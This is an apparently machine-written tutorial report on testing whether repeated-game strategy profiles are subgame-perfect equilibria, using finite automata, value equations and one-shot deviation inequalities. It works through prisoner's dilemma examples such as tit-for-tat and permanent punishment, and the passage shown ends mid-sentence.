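# How to check whether a strategy profile in a repeated game is an equilibrium, using value equations and incentive inequalities

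## Repeated games, equilibrium and strategies described by states

A repeated game is a model in which the same players repeatedly face the same decision and can base their current actions on what happened earlier. Economists use it as their basic model of long-run relationships. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) lists collusion among firms, informal insurance, the credibility of governments and the evolution of reciprocal altruism among the model's applications. In each of these, the question is whether any player would gain by departing from a proposed pattern of behaviour if they expected the others to follow it.

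For a large class of strategy profiles, we can check whether a profile is an equilibrium by solving a few linear equations and then testing a few inequalities. The equations give the payoff each player can expect from each situation that the profile distinguishes. We must first write the profile in a form with finitely many parts, which is harder than it sounds because the game never ends.

### The running game

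The *stage game* is the game the players play in each period. The example throughout is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs are below, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These numbers are common in the literature. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) uses them, and Wolitzky uses the same table with the actions renamed "effort" and "shirk".

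Suppose the players meet only once. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 from defecting and −1 from cooperating. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, and the same holds for player 2. Randomising does not help, since a player who cooperates with probability p gets p points less on average than one who defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and each player gets 0, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

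If the game is repeated a known, finite number of times, both players still defect in every period. In the last period they have no future payoffs to protect, so both defect. Behaviour in the second-to-last period therefore cannot affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *Repeated Games*, prove the analogous result for every stage game with a single equilibrium payoff. The argument depends on there being a last period, which an infinite horizon removes. Osborne and Rubinstein consider the infinite model appropriate whenever the players believe, after each period, that another one will follow, so the model does not require anyone to live forever.

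### Histories, strategies and average payoffs

The periods are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. An *action profile* is a list of one action per player, such as (D, C) when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. A *history* is the list of all action profiles so far, and it is empty at the start. We assume for now that both players see every past action. The running game has four possible action profiles per period, so there are 4 possible histories after one period, 16 after two and more than a million after ten.

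A strategy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every one of these histories, including those that could not occur if the player followed the strategy. For example, a player who intends always to cooperate must still specify what to do after having defected. This requirement matters later in the report. A *strategy profile* consists of one strategy for each player.

Any strategy profile generates a stream of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂, … for each player (expected payoffs, if someone randomises). To compare infinite streams one needs weights, and the usual choice is a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1, which gives the total

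u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, interprets δ either as a measure of impatience, so that a point next period is worth only δ points now, or as the probability that the game continues after each period. In the second case, the players reach period t with probability δᵗ, and the sum above is the expected total payoff. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, find the second more natural for artificial agents, because any machine may break down and it is doubtful that a machine should value the future as people do.

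These totals are hard to compare with the payoffs in the table because they grow as δ approaches 1. The *average payoff* is the total multiplied by (1−δ), so a player who receives u in every period has an average payoff of u. If S = 1 + δ + δ² + …, then δS = S − 1, because multiplying by δ removes the first term, and so S = 1/(1−δ). The total is uS = u/(1−δ), and multiplying by (1−δ) leaves u. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 in every period gives a total of 20 and an average of 2. Under the continuation reading, S is the expected number of periods (ten in this case), so the average payoff is the expected total divided by the expected length of the game.

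A stream that is not constant shows what δ does. Take 3, −1, 2, 2, 2, …, in which a player gains a point in period 0, loses three in period 1 and gets 2 ever after. Its average payoff is

(1−δ)(3 − δ) + 2δ².

At δ = 0.9 this comes to 1.83, which is worse than a steady 2. At δ = 0.2 it comes to 2.32, which is better, and the two streams tie at δ = 1/3. Some authors instead use the undiscounted long-run average, which is 2 for both streams whatever happens in the first two periods. As Osborne and Rubinstein note, that criterion ignores payoff differences in any finite number of periods. A method that checks for gains from a single departure from a plan needs a criterion under which one period counts, so discounting suits it. Both players here have the same δ. With different discount factors, they could trade early payoffs against late ones and reach pairs of averages that no mixture of the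 four cells in the table can produce.

### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

Write σ for a strategy profile, σᵢ for player i's part of it and σ₋ᵢ for everybody else's, and let Uᵢ be player i's average payoff. The profile is a *Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ).

This definition compares complete plans at the start of the game. Ali objects that it permits irrational behaviour after histories that the profile never produces. A threat can deter a defection even if carrying it out would be foolish, because in equilibrium the player who makes the threat never has to act on it.

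Burkov and Chaib-draa give an example in a game slightly different from the running one. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. In this game, player 2 gets −2 per period from mutual defection but −1 from cooperating against a defector. The threat of permanent defection keeps player 1 cooperating, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But once player 1 has defected, player 2 does better by cooperating than by punishing, and player 1 can work this out in advance.

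A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such cases. It is a profile that is a Nash equilibrium after every history, including the histories that it never produces. Behaviour after those histories matters because the reaction players expect is what deters them from defecting, so it must be a reaction the players would carry out. In the running game, permanent defection meets this requirement, unlike the threat in Burkov and Chaib-draa's example, because a player facing a defector gets 0 from defecting and −1 from cooperating. Whether the threat is severe enough to deter defection depends on δ.

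The definition makes sense after every history because the game that remains is the same infinitely repeated game. What σ prescribes from any history onward is therefore also a strategy profile for the original game, and we can check it for any property we could check σ for.

A repeated game always has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the players can repeat an equilibrium of the stage game in every period, whatever has happened before. Future play then does not depend on today's actions, so each player does best by choosing the best action for today, which the stage-game equilibrium already prescribes. In the running example, this is the profile in which both players always defect. Checking for equilibrium takes more work in the more interesting profiles, where future play depends on current actions.

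### Why a direct check is hopeless

Taken literally, the definition of subgame perfection requires comparing each player's strategy in σ with every alternative strategy after every history, which Ali calls "simply infeasible". There are infinitely many histories and uncountably many strategies. In the running game, the first three periods alone contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories at which a player must choose between two actions, so each player has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 pure plans for those periods.

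Two ideas simplify the check. First, under discounting, it is enough to consider deviations that change a player's strategy at a single history, a result known as the one-shot deviation principle. Second, describing strategies by states allows histories that lead to the same state to be checked together.

### Describing a profile by states

Most strategies that people describe in words depend on very little of the past. "Cooperate until anyone defects, then defect forever" depends only on whether the history contains a defection. If two histories agree on this, the strategy prescribes the same behaviour after both, now and at every later date, so we can group them into one class and call the class a *state*. Rubinstein credits Robert Aumann with suggesting in 1981 the use of finite automata, a device from the theory of computation, in repeated games. Rubinstein himself studied players who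 want to avoid complicated rules, and he measured a rule's complexity by its number of states. The equilibrium check does not need this assumption about players and uses automata only as notation.

In Burkov and Chaib-draa's definition, an *automaton* for a strategy profile has four parts:

- a set of states Q;
- an initial state q⁰, in which play begins;
- an action rule f, which gives the action (or the probabilities of the actions) for each player in each state;
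- a transition rule τ, which gives the next state for every combination of a current state and an action profile.

In period 0 the players take the actions f(q⁰). If the resulting action profile is a, the next state is τ(q⁰, a), the players then take the actions f(τ(q⁰, a)), and so on. To find what the strategy profile prescribes after a given history, one starts at q⁰, uses τ to update the state after each action profile in the history, and applies f to the final state.

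For permanent punishment two states suffice. Call them N, for normal, and P, for punishment. Play begins in N. Both players cooperate in N and defect in P. On paper this is a pair of circles. An arrow for (C, C) loops from N back to itself, a second arrow for the other three action profiles runs from N to P, and a third loops from P back to P whatever happens. The same transition rule in full:

| Current state | After (C, C) | After (D, C) | After (C, D) | After (D, D) |
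|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** (both cooperate) | N | P | P | P |
| **P** (both defect) | P | P | P | P |

After the history (C, C), (D, C), (C, C), both players defect. The automaton starts in N, stays there after the first period, moves to P after the second and remains in P after the third, even though both players cooperated in that period. Of the 64 histories of length three, one leads to N and the other 63 lead to P. The share leading to N shrinks as histories get longer, but the automaton always has only two states.

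Any two histories that lead to the same state have the same future under the profile. The state determines the current actions through f. The state and the actions played then determine the next state through τ, and the same holds in every later period. The remaining game is also identical, so a player who could gain by deviating after one of these histories could gain by the same deviation after any of the others. Testing one history per state is therefore enough, which for permanent punishment means two tests per player instead of infinitely many.

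Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, show that the smallest automaton for a strategy has one state for each distinct strategy it induces across all subgames. Some strategies need infinitely many states. An example is cooperating only in periods 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever the opponent does. A finite automaton cannot play this strategy, because against an opponent who always takes the same action it must eventually cycle, and the gaps between square numbers keep growing. The restriction to finite automata therefore excludes some profiles, but perhaps little of economic interest, since Kalai and Stanford also show that finite automata can approximate every subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff.

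### What follows the actions nobody is meant to take

The transition rule is the easiest part of an automaton to get wrong. It needs eight entries, because subgame perfection requires the strategy profile to be an equilibrium after each of the four action profiles in both states. Entries are easy to omit in state N, where only (C, C) should occur. The rule must depend on a player's own action as well as the opponent's. Osborne and Rubinstein admit that this is less natural than a rule based only on the opponent's behaviour, but they include it because a strategy must cover histories inconsistent with the player's own plan.

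Comparing Osborne and Rubinstein's version of permanent punishment with Rubinstein's earlier one shows the difference. In Osborne and Rubinstein's, a player switches to defection after any outcome other than mutual cooperation, as in the table above. In Rubinstein's, each player has a separate machine that cooperates as long as the opponent does, and reacts only to the opponent's move. When nobody deviates, the two versions produce identical play. If player 1 defects once, both players defect from the next period on under the first version. Under Rubinstein's, player 2's machine switches to defection, but player 1's machine continues to cooperate because player 2 had cooperated until then. Player 1's plan is then to cooperate for one more period against an opponent who will defect forever, which loses one point and gains nothing. With discounting, no player would follow that plan, so Rubinstein's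 version is not subgame-perfect for any δ. This did not trouble Rubinstein, because his solution concept imposes its conditions only along the path that the machines follow.

Verbal descriptions of temporary punishments are even more likely to have gaps. "If the other player defects, defect for three periods and then forgive" does not specify whether a new defection during the three periods restarts the count, or what happens if the punisher cooperates when a punishment is due. Osborne and Rubinstein's machine for this strategy has one cooperative state and three punishment states, and it moves through the punishment states in order regardless of what anyone does. A rule that restarted the count after a new defection would also fit the English sentence, but it would be a different strategy, with different consequences for a player considering a deviation during a punishment.

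## Value equations and the one-shot deviation principle, 1953 to 1965

Once we have written a strategy profile as a finite automaton, we need to find each state's value to each player and check whether any player could gain by deviating. Mathematicians developed methods for both between 1953 and 1965, mostly for problems with a single decision-maker.

Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. Two players move among finitely many states, and in each state they choose actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine how much player 1 wins from player 2, and the probabilities that the game ends or moves to another state. Shapley assumed that every pair of actions in every state carries some chance of ending the game. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*,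 works through the proof, writing s for the smallest of these chances and M for the largest payoff. The game lasts beyond t steps with probability at most (1−s)ᵗ, so neither player can expect to win more than M/s in total. If s is 0.1 and M is 3, that limit is 30, and expected winnings after the first 50 steps are at most about 0.15.

Shapley then represented future play from each state by a single number, the state's value. This is the value of a one-period game in which the payoff from each outcome is the current payoff plus the expected value of the next state. With N states, this gives N equations in N unknowns, which have exactly one solution.

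A stochastic game in which only one player has choices to make is a problem in dynamic programming, the theory of sequences of decisions in which each affects the next. Ronald Howard studied such problems in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (1958), and in the book that grew out of it, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960). His method, policy improvement, starts from any rule that assigns an action to each state. One solves linear equations for the value of each state under that rule, finds the states where a different action for one step would do better, and changes the rule there. When no such state remains, the rule is optimal.

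David Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) gave a simpler treatment of this. In the abstract, Blackwell credits Howard with solving the discounted problem and treats the undiscounted one as a limiting case. His later paper, *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965), dealt with more general sets of states, which raise measurability questions that do not arise for a finite automaton.

Checking a strategy profile amounts to one round of policy improvement for each player, with the other players' strategies held fixed. We solve for each player's values and look for an action that improves on them, and the profile fails the check if any player has one.

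### What each state is worth

When everyone follows the profile, uᵢ(q) is player i's expected payoff in the current period if the state is q, and P(q, q′) is the probability that the next state is q′. If nobody randomises, each row of P has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

A player who receives the stream u₀, u₁, u₂, … has an average payoff of

(1−δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …) = (1−δ)u₀ + δ × (1−δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + …).

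The last factor, (1−δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + …), is the average payoff of the stream that starts one period later. Its expected value depends only on the next state. The *continuation value* vᵢ(q), the average payoff player i expects from state q onward, therefore satisfies

vᵢ(q) = (1−δ)uᵢ(q) + δ Σ P(q, q′) vᵢ(q′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states q′. There is one such equation per state. If we stack the values and payoffs into vectors and drop the player's index, the whole system is

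v = (1−δ)u + δPv.

Each player has a separate system, but P is the same in all of them, since all players move through the same states. Only u changes. Moving the v terms to one side gives (I − δP)v = (1−δ)u, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

v = (1−δ)(I − δP)⁻¹u.

This formula requires I − δP to have an inverse, which it always does when δ is below 1. Suppose that (I − δP)x = 0, so that x = δPx, and let m be the largest absolute value among the entries of x. The entries in each row of P are probabilities that sum to 1, so every entry of Px is a weighted average of the entries of x and has absolute value at most m. Since x = δPx, it follows that m ≤ δm, so m = 0 because δ is below 1. Therefore (I − δP)x = 0 only when x = 0, which means that the square matrix I − δP has an inverse.

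The inverse also equals I + δP + δ²P² + …, where the entries of Pᵗ are the probabilities of being in each state t periods from now. If we multiply this sum by (1−δ), each row consists of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and each weight is the discounted share of time that play spends in a given state. A continuation value is thus a weighted average of stage payoffs. In the running game it must lie between −1 and 3, so we can quickly spot a mistake if a calculated value falls outside that range.

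This method fails at δ = 1 because each row of I − P sums to 0, so the matrix sends a vector of ones to zero and has no inverse. The equation becomes v = Pv, which no longer contains the payoffs and holds for any constant vector. One can often still find a long-run average by solving for δ below 1 and letting δ approach 1, as Blackwell did. With discounting, if a policy is optimal, then so is the policy that repeats its first decision rule forever, so a decision-maker need only consider rules that depend on the current state. Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, could not draw the same conclusion for long-run averages in general.

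### Tit-for-tat as a four-state system

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first period and then copies the opponent's previous action. When both players use it, the profile needs four states, one for each pair of actions it can prescribe. In state DC, for example, player 1 is supposed to defect and player 2 to cooperate. If they do, each copies the other's action in the next period, so the next state is CD.

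| State | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 2 | 2 | CC |
| **DC** | 3 | −1 | CD |
| **CD** | −1 | 3 | DC |
| **DD** | 0 | 0 | DD |

Play starts in CC and stays there. The other three states matter only after a departure from the plan. Player 1's four equations are

- v(CC) = 2(1−δ) + δv(CC)
- v(DC) = 3(1−δ) + δv(CD)
- v(CD) = −(1−δ) + δv(DC)
- v(DD) = δv(DD)

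The first gives v(CC) = 2 and the last gives v(DD) = 0. The middle two depend on each other. Substituting the equation for v(CD) into the one for v(DC) gives (1−δ²)v(DC) = (1−δ)(3−δ). Since 1−δ² = (1−δ)(1+δ), we get

v(DC) = (3−δ)/(1+δ) and v(CD) = (3δ−1)/(1+δ).

With δ = 0.9, these values are about 1.11 and 0.89. They add up to 2 for every δ because player 2's value in DC equals player 1's value in CD, and the two players together receive 3 − 1 = 2 in every period of the alternation.

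Suppose player 1 takes the other action once and follows tit-for-tat afterwards. In CC, defecting produces the action profile (D, C), so the next state is CD and the deviation is worth 3(1−δ) + δv(CD), which equals v(DC). In DC, cooperating returns play to CC and is worth 2. In CD, defecting against a defector leads to DD and is worth 0. In DD, cooperating gives −1 today and leads to DC, so it is worth v(CD).

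| State | Following the plan | Deviating once | No gain if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 2 | (3−δ)/(1+δ) | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| **DC** | (3−δ)/(1+δ) | 2 | δ ≤ 1/3 |
| **CD** | (3δ−1)/(1+δ) | 0 | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| **DD** | 0 | (3δ−1)/(1+δ) | δ ≤ 1/3 |

Player 2's conditions are the same by symmetry. All four conditions hold at once only at δ = 1/3, where player 1's values are 2, 2, 0 and 0 and every comparison is a tie. At any other discount factor, tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect in the running game.

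All four tests have the same threshold, δ = 1/3, because of the payoffs. In the running game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's cooperation raises it by 3 whatever the player does. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating today lowers the player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 next period, which is worth 3δ today. A player should therefore always cooperate if δ is above 1/3 and always defect if it is below 1/3. Tit-for-tat prescribes cooperation in two of the states and defection in the other two, so it can be optimal in all four only if the player is indifferent, which requires δ = 1/3.

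When players are patient, tit-for-tat fails the one-shot test in DC and DD, where it keeps retaliation going. Suppose δ = 0.9 and player 1 has defected once from CC. If player 1 then follows tit-for-tat, player 1's payoffs are 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on, with an average of 1.11. If player 1 instead cooperates from then on, the payoffs are 3, −1, 2, 2, 2, …, the stream from the previous section, with an average of 1.83. But cooperating in period 2, when tit-for-tat calls for retaliation, is a second deviation, so the one-shot test in CC must use 1.11.

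### The one-shot deviation principle

The four tests covered only single departures. A player could also deviate in several periods, at random times or forever, and subgame perfection requires that the player not gain from any of these either. By the *one-shot deviation principle*, checking single departures is enough if players discount and stage payoffs are bounded. Under those conditions, a profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by departing from it at that history alone. Ali stresses that we must measure the gain from the history at which the departure occurs, even if the profile never leads there.

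For an automaton this gives an *incentive constraint* for every player i, state q and action a:

vᵢ(q) ≥ (1−δ)uᵢ(a, f₋ᵢ(q)) + δE[vᵢ(q′)].

Here f₋ᵢ(q) is what the other players do in state q, q′ is the state the transition rule gives when player i takes action a, and E is the expected value over any randomisation.

If a one-shot deviation is profitable, the profile is not subgame-perfect, because a one-shot deviation is itself a deviation. The converse is less obvious, because a player might accept losses from several deviations to reach a good position later. There are two standard proofs that this cannot help when no one-shot deviation is profitable.

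Ali's proof, which covers pure strategies, first shortens the deviation to finitely many periods. Suppose some deviation raises a player's average payoff by ε > 0, perhaps by departing from the plan in infinitely many periods. Stage payoffs in the running game differ by at most 4, so play from period T onward can change the average by at most 4δᵀ. We choose T large enough that 4δᵀ < ε/2. A player who deviates as before until period T and then returns to the plan keeps more than half the gain. With δ = 0.9 and a gain of 0.1, T = 42 is enough.

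We are left with a profitable deviation that ends by period T. Consider the last period in which it departs from the plan. From the history at that point, the player departs once and then follows the plan. This is a one-shot deviation, which by assumption is not profitable, so undoing it does not lower the player's payoff. The remaining deviation is still profitable and ends at least one period earlier, and we can undo its last departure for the same reason. After at most T such steps, the player follows the plan in every period but still gets more than the plan gives, which is impossible. So one of the departures must have been profitable by itself.

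The other proof uses dynamic programming and also allows for random actions. Hold the other players' strategies fixed. Player i then faces a decision problem with the automaton's states, in which each action brings a payoff and a next state. Let w be any guess at what the states are worth, and define a new guess Tw by letting player i choose the best action today on the assumption that w is right from tomorrow on:

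(Tw)(q) = max over a of [(1−δ)uᵢ(a, f₋ᵢ(q)) + δE[w(q′)]].

T now stands for this operation rather than a number of periods. The equation w = Tw is the *Bellman optimality equation*. If player i has no profitable one-shot deviation, player i's continuation values v solve it, because the prescribed action yields v(q) by the value equation and no other action yields more by the incentive constraints.

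The best payoffs that player i could obtain with any strategy also solve the equation, since doing as well as possible from q means choosing the best action today and then doing as well as possible from the next state. The solution is unique because T brings any two different guesses closer together. If two guesses w and w′ differ by at most c in every state, replacing w with w′ changes the expected value of the next state by at most c, so the bracket changes by at most δc for any given action. The maximum then also changes by at most δc, and so Tw and Tw′ differ by at most δc. An operation that shrinks all distances like this is a *contraction*. If w and w′ were both solutions, T would leave them unchanged and yet bring them closer together, which is possible only if they are equal. So v is the best that player i can do from every state.

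Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, gets there more directly, by adding inequalities. Let player i use any strategy against the profile, however complicated. If no one-shot deviation pays, then in every period t, after every history,

(1−δ)E[uₜ] + δE[v(qₜ₊₁)] ≤ v(qₜ).

We take expectations over histories, multiply the inequality for period t by δᵗ, and sum over all periods. The term δᵗ⁺¹v(qₜ₊₁) on the left cancels against the same term on the right of the next period's inequality. This leaves the average payoff of the deviator's strategy on the left and v(q₀), the value of following the plan from the start, on the right. This strategy may depend on the whole history and not just on the automaton's state, so a deviator gains nothing by keeping track of more than the state.

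These arguments have close forerunners in work from the early 1960s. Ogawara restates a theorem of Blackwell's for a single decision-maker, which says that a policy is optimal if no other decision rule, used for one step before switching to the policy, does better than using the policy from the start. A companion theorem says that if the one-step change does help, repeating it forever also beats the original policy. Ogawara presents the two results as the basis of policy improvement.

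Tit-for-tat illustrates this. If player 2 uses it, δ = 0.9, and player 1 has the tit-for-tat values from above, player 1's tests fail in DC and DD, where cooperating would be better. Changing both entries gives the rule "always cooperate". Under this rule, player 1's value is 2 when player 2 is about to cooperate and −0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7 when player 2 is about to defect. Defecting once would yield 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.83 in the first case and 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53 in the second, both less than following the rule. Always cooperating is therefore a best reply to tit-for-tat, and it earns 2. Tit-for-tat also earns 2 against itself, so it is a Nash equilibrium at this discount factor even though it fails two of the four tests.

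Finding an equilibrium is harder than checking one because improving one player's strategy changes the problem that the others face. Sorin points out that the operation is no longer monotone when the players' interests are not directly opposed, and therefore uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists. Unlike a contraction argument, this theorem does not supply a converging procedure. The check is unaffected because it takes the strategies as given.

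### When the inequalities hold only approximately

Sorin's addition also shows what happens if the incentive constraints fail by a small amount. Suppose that no one-shot deviation gains more than ε in any state, with the gain measured in average payoff from that state onward. Each inequality then has an extra ε on the right. After multiplication by δᵗ, the extra terms add up to

ε + δε + δ²ε + … = ε/(1−δ).

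A deviation of any length therefore gains at most ε/(1−δ). Sorin derives the same bound for Shapley's two-player games, written as ε/λ with λ = 1−δ.

The bound is tight. Suppose both players' strategies are to cooperate in every period regardless of history. A player who defects once gains one point in that period and loses nothing later, so the one-shot gain is (1−δ) × 1, or 0.1 at δ = 0.9. A player who defects in every period gains an average of 1, which equals the bound of 0.1/(1−0.9).

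This matters when the inequalities are checked numerically, because some rounding error is unavoidable. If a program accepts one-shot gains of up to 0.001, then at δ = 0.99 the check guarantees only that no deviation gains more than 0.1. Keeping the same guarantee as δ gets closer to 1 requires a smaller tolerance.

### Payoffs that depend on the infinite future

The truncation proof assumed that the distant future has little effect on payoffs. Dall'Ara, in *Repeated Games with Observable Actions*, calls this condition *continuity at infinity*. It requires that the largest possible payoff difference between two infinite histories that agree in the first k periods shrink to 0 as k grows. In the running game this difference is at most 4δᵏ, so the condition holds. It holds generally if payoffs are discounted and stage payoffs are bounded.

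The one-shot deviation principle can fail when the distant future still has a large effect on payoffs. Suppose a single player decides in each period whether to stop or continue. Stopping ends the game with a payoff of 0, and the player earns 1 only by continuing forever. Consider the plan of stopping at every opportunity. A one-shot deviation means continuing once and then stopping in the next period, which still pays 0. Continuing for any finite number of periods and then stopping also pays 0. No one-shot deviation improves on the plan in any period, yet continuing forever would earn 1.

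Both proofs fail in this example, for related reasons. We cannot cut the profitable deviation short, because the whole gain lies beyond every finite period. Two histories that agree for a million periods can still differ by 1 in payoff. Without discounting, the Bellman equation for the value of being allowed to choose is v = max(0, v). It has many solutions, including 0, the plan's value, and 1, the most the player can get. The test confirms that the plan's value solves this equation, but that does not show the plan is optimal.

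Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues (2015), in *Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability*, give a two-player example in which each player minimises a cost that depends only on where play ends up. Under the profile they consider, player 2 leaves a loop at a cost of 1. Player 2's cost is still 1 after going round the loop once more before leaving, but it is 0 if player 2 goes round forever. No one-shot deviation from the profile is profitable, but the profile is not subgame-perfect, and the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

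In the same paper, Brihaye and colleagues show that, in any game of the kind they study, a profile that resists all one-shot deviations also resists every deviation with finitely many departures, because the argument of undoing the last departure does not need discounting. Only deviations with infinitely many departures can still be profitable. To rule these out, it is enough that an endless deviation never yields more than the limit of what its truncated versions yield, which is a weaker condition than full continuity. For example, if the player in the stopping game lost 1 by continuing forever instead of earning 1, payoffs would still jump at infinity, but the player would not gain by continuing forever, so the one-shot test would give the right answer.

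Abramsky and Winschel (2018) prove a one-deviation principle with no continuity assumption in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*. This is only an apparent exception, because their definition of subgame perfection already consists of one-shot comparisons. It compares only the two choices available at each point of the game, with the profile fixing behaviour after each choice. The theorem therefore does not rule out a profitable endless deviation like the one in the stopping game.

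Discounting alone is not enough either, because stage payoffs or promised future values could grow faster than δᵗ shrinks. This cannot happen for the profiles here, because a finite automaton with finite payoffs has finitely many continuation values. It can happen when we allow infinitely many states or choose continuation values freely.

### Why the path of play is not enough

For a profile to be a Nash equilibrium, it is necessary but not sufficient that no one-shot deviation is profitable at the histories the profile actually produces. The condition is necessary because a player with such a deviation could gain from the start of the game. Ali gives students the natural conjecture that it is also sufficient and asks them to examine it.

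Ali's example uses a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs from the running game: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Both players use tit-for-tat, so on the path they always cooperate and get 3 each. If player 1 defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat, player 1's payoffs alternate between 4 and −1, and their discounted average is (4−δ)/(1+δ). At δ = 0.3 this is 2.85, which is less than 3, so the one-shot deviation lowers player 1's payoff.

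If player 1 defects forever, player 1 earns 4 in the first period and 1 in every later period, for an average of 4(1−δ) + δ = 4 − 3δ. At δ = 0.3 this is 3.1, which is more than the 3 from cooperating. Tit-for-tat is therefore not a Nash equilibrium at this discount factor, although it passes the one-shot test at every history on the path. It passes that test when δ ≥ 1/4 but is a Nash equilibrium only when δ ≥ 1/3.

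The failure occurs in state CD, which follows the first defection. Under tit-for-tat, player 1 cooperates there against an opponent who is about to defect, which is worth (4δ−1)/(1+δ), or 0.15 at δ = 0.3. Defecting instead leads to permanent mutual defection, worth 1. This one-shot deviation is profitable, but a check confined to the path does not cover it. The gain of 0.85 comes one period after the original defection, so it adds 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25, to the value of that defection, raising it from 2.85 to 3.1.

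The one-shot deviation principle still holds here, because it concerns all histories and is about subgame perfection. The problem would not appear in the running game, where defecting once and defecting forever against tit-for-tat both stop being profitable at δ = 1/3.

With Ali's payoffs, no discount factor makes tit-for-tat subgame-perfect. The conditions are δ ≥ 1/4 in CC, δ ≤ 1/4 in DC and δ ≥ 2/3 in CD, and no δ satisfies the last two together. The thresholds coincide in the running game, but they differ here because defecting gains one point against a cooperator and two against a defector.

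### Slips in the bookkeeping

Most errors in these calculations are small and produce plausible answers. One is to compare a discounted sum with an average. In state CC of the running game, a player who follows tit-for-tat receives a total of 2/(1−δ), while the average payoff from defecting once is (3−δ)/(1+δ). At δ = 0.2 these are 2.5 and 2.33, so defecting appears worse than cooperating. The averages are 2 and 2.33, so defecting is actually better. The mistaken comparison makes cooperating appear at least as good as defecting for any δ above about 0.17, roughly half the true threshold. Using sums throughout also works, because the value equation is then V = u + δPV, every value is 1/(1−δ) times the corresponding average, and the inequalities are equivalent.

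Another easy mistake is to compute average values correctly but omit the factor (1−δ) on today's payoff in the incentive constraint. For state CC this gives 2 + 2δ ≥ 3 + δv(CD) instead of 2(1−δ) + 2δ ≥ 3(1−δ) + δv(CD). Substituting v(CD) = (3δ−1)/(1+δ) reduces the faulty version to (1−δ)² ≤ 0, which is false for every δ below 1, so one would wrongly conclude that no amount of patience deters a defection. At δ = 0.9 the correct gain today is 0.1 and the future loss is 0.99, but the faulty inequality uses a gain of 1. The earlier range check reveals the error, because the right-hand side at δ = 0.9 is 3.81 and no average payoff in the running game can exceed 3.

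The third mistake is to use the wrong next state after a deviation. In DD, both players are due to defect. If player 1 cooperates there, player 2 copies the cooperation, so the next state is DC and the deviation is worth (3δ−1)/(1+δ), which is positive for δ above 1/3. Someone who assumes that mutual defection continues will count only the point lost today, value the deviation at −(1−δ), and find that the test passes for every δ. In DC, cooperation by player 1 leads to CC, and using CD as the next state instead makes that test pass for every δ too. Someone who checks CC and CD correctly but makes this mistake in DC and DD will conclude that tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect whenever δ is at least 1/3.

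If we always send a deviator to the state that would have followed obedience, the future terms on both sides of the inequality are equal and cancel, leaving only a comparison of stage payoffs, as if the game were played once. We can avoid this by writing down the action profile that results from the deviation and looking up its entry in the transition rule. Here the state label CD means that player 1 is *due* to cooperate and player 2 to defect. Some authors instead label a state by the actions the players have just taken, and under that convention tit-for-tat has player 1 defect and player 2 cooperate in state CD. Either convention works, but combining a transition rule written for one with values computed for the other gives wrong answers.

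## Punishment schemes with pure actions, 1971 to 1988

After one defection under tit-for-tat, the players take turns punishing each other. Most of the schemes below avoid this by having both players enter and leave the punishment phase together. Players never randomise in these schemes, and each scheme is checked in the same way as tit-for-tat.

### Permanent punishment

The two-state automaton from the first section has both players cooperate in N until somebody defects, and then defect forever in P. Its value equations are v(N) = 2(1−δ) + δv(N) and v(P) = δv(P), so v(N) = 2 and v(P) = 0. Each player has two incentive constraints:

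- in N, 2 ≥ 3(1−δ) + δ × 0, which gives δ ≥ 1/3;
- in P, 0 ≥ −(1−δ) + δ × 0, which always holds.

The profile is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when δ is at least 1/3.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, applied the same idea to games in general. After any deviation, the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game. Friedman showed that this threat can sustain any outcome that the players prefer to the stage-game equilibrium, provided they are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin describe this work as an early exception in a literature that mostly left out discounting.

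How patient they must be follows from one inequality. Suppose that a player gets v per period from the agreement, d from the best deviation and e from the stage-game equilibrium. Then v ≥ (1−δ)d + δe, or

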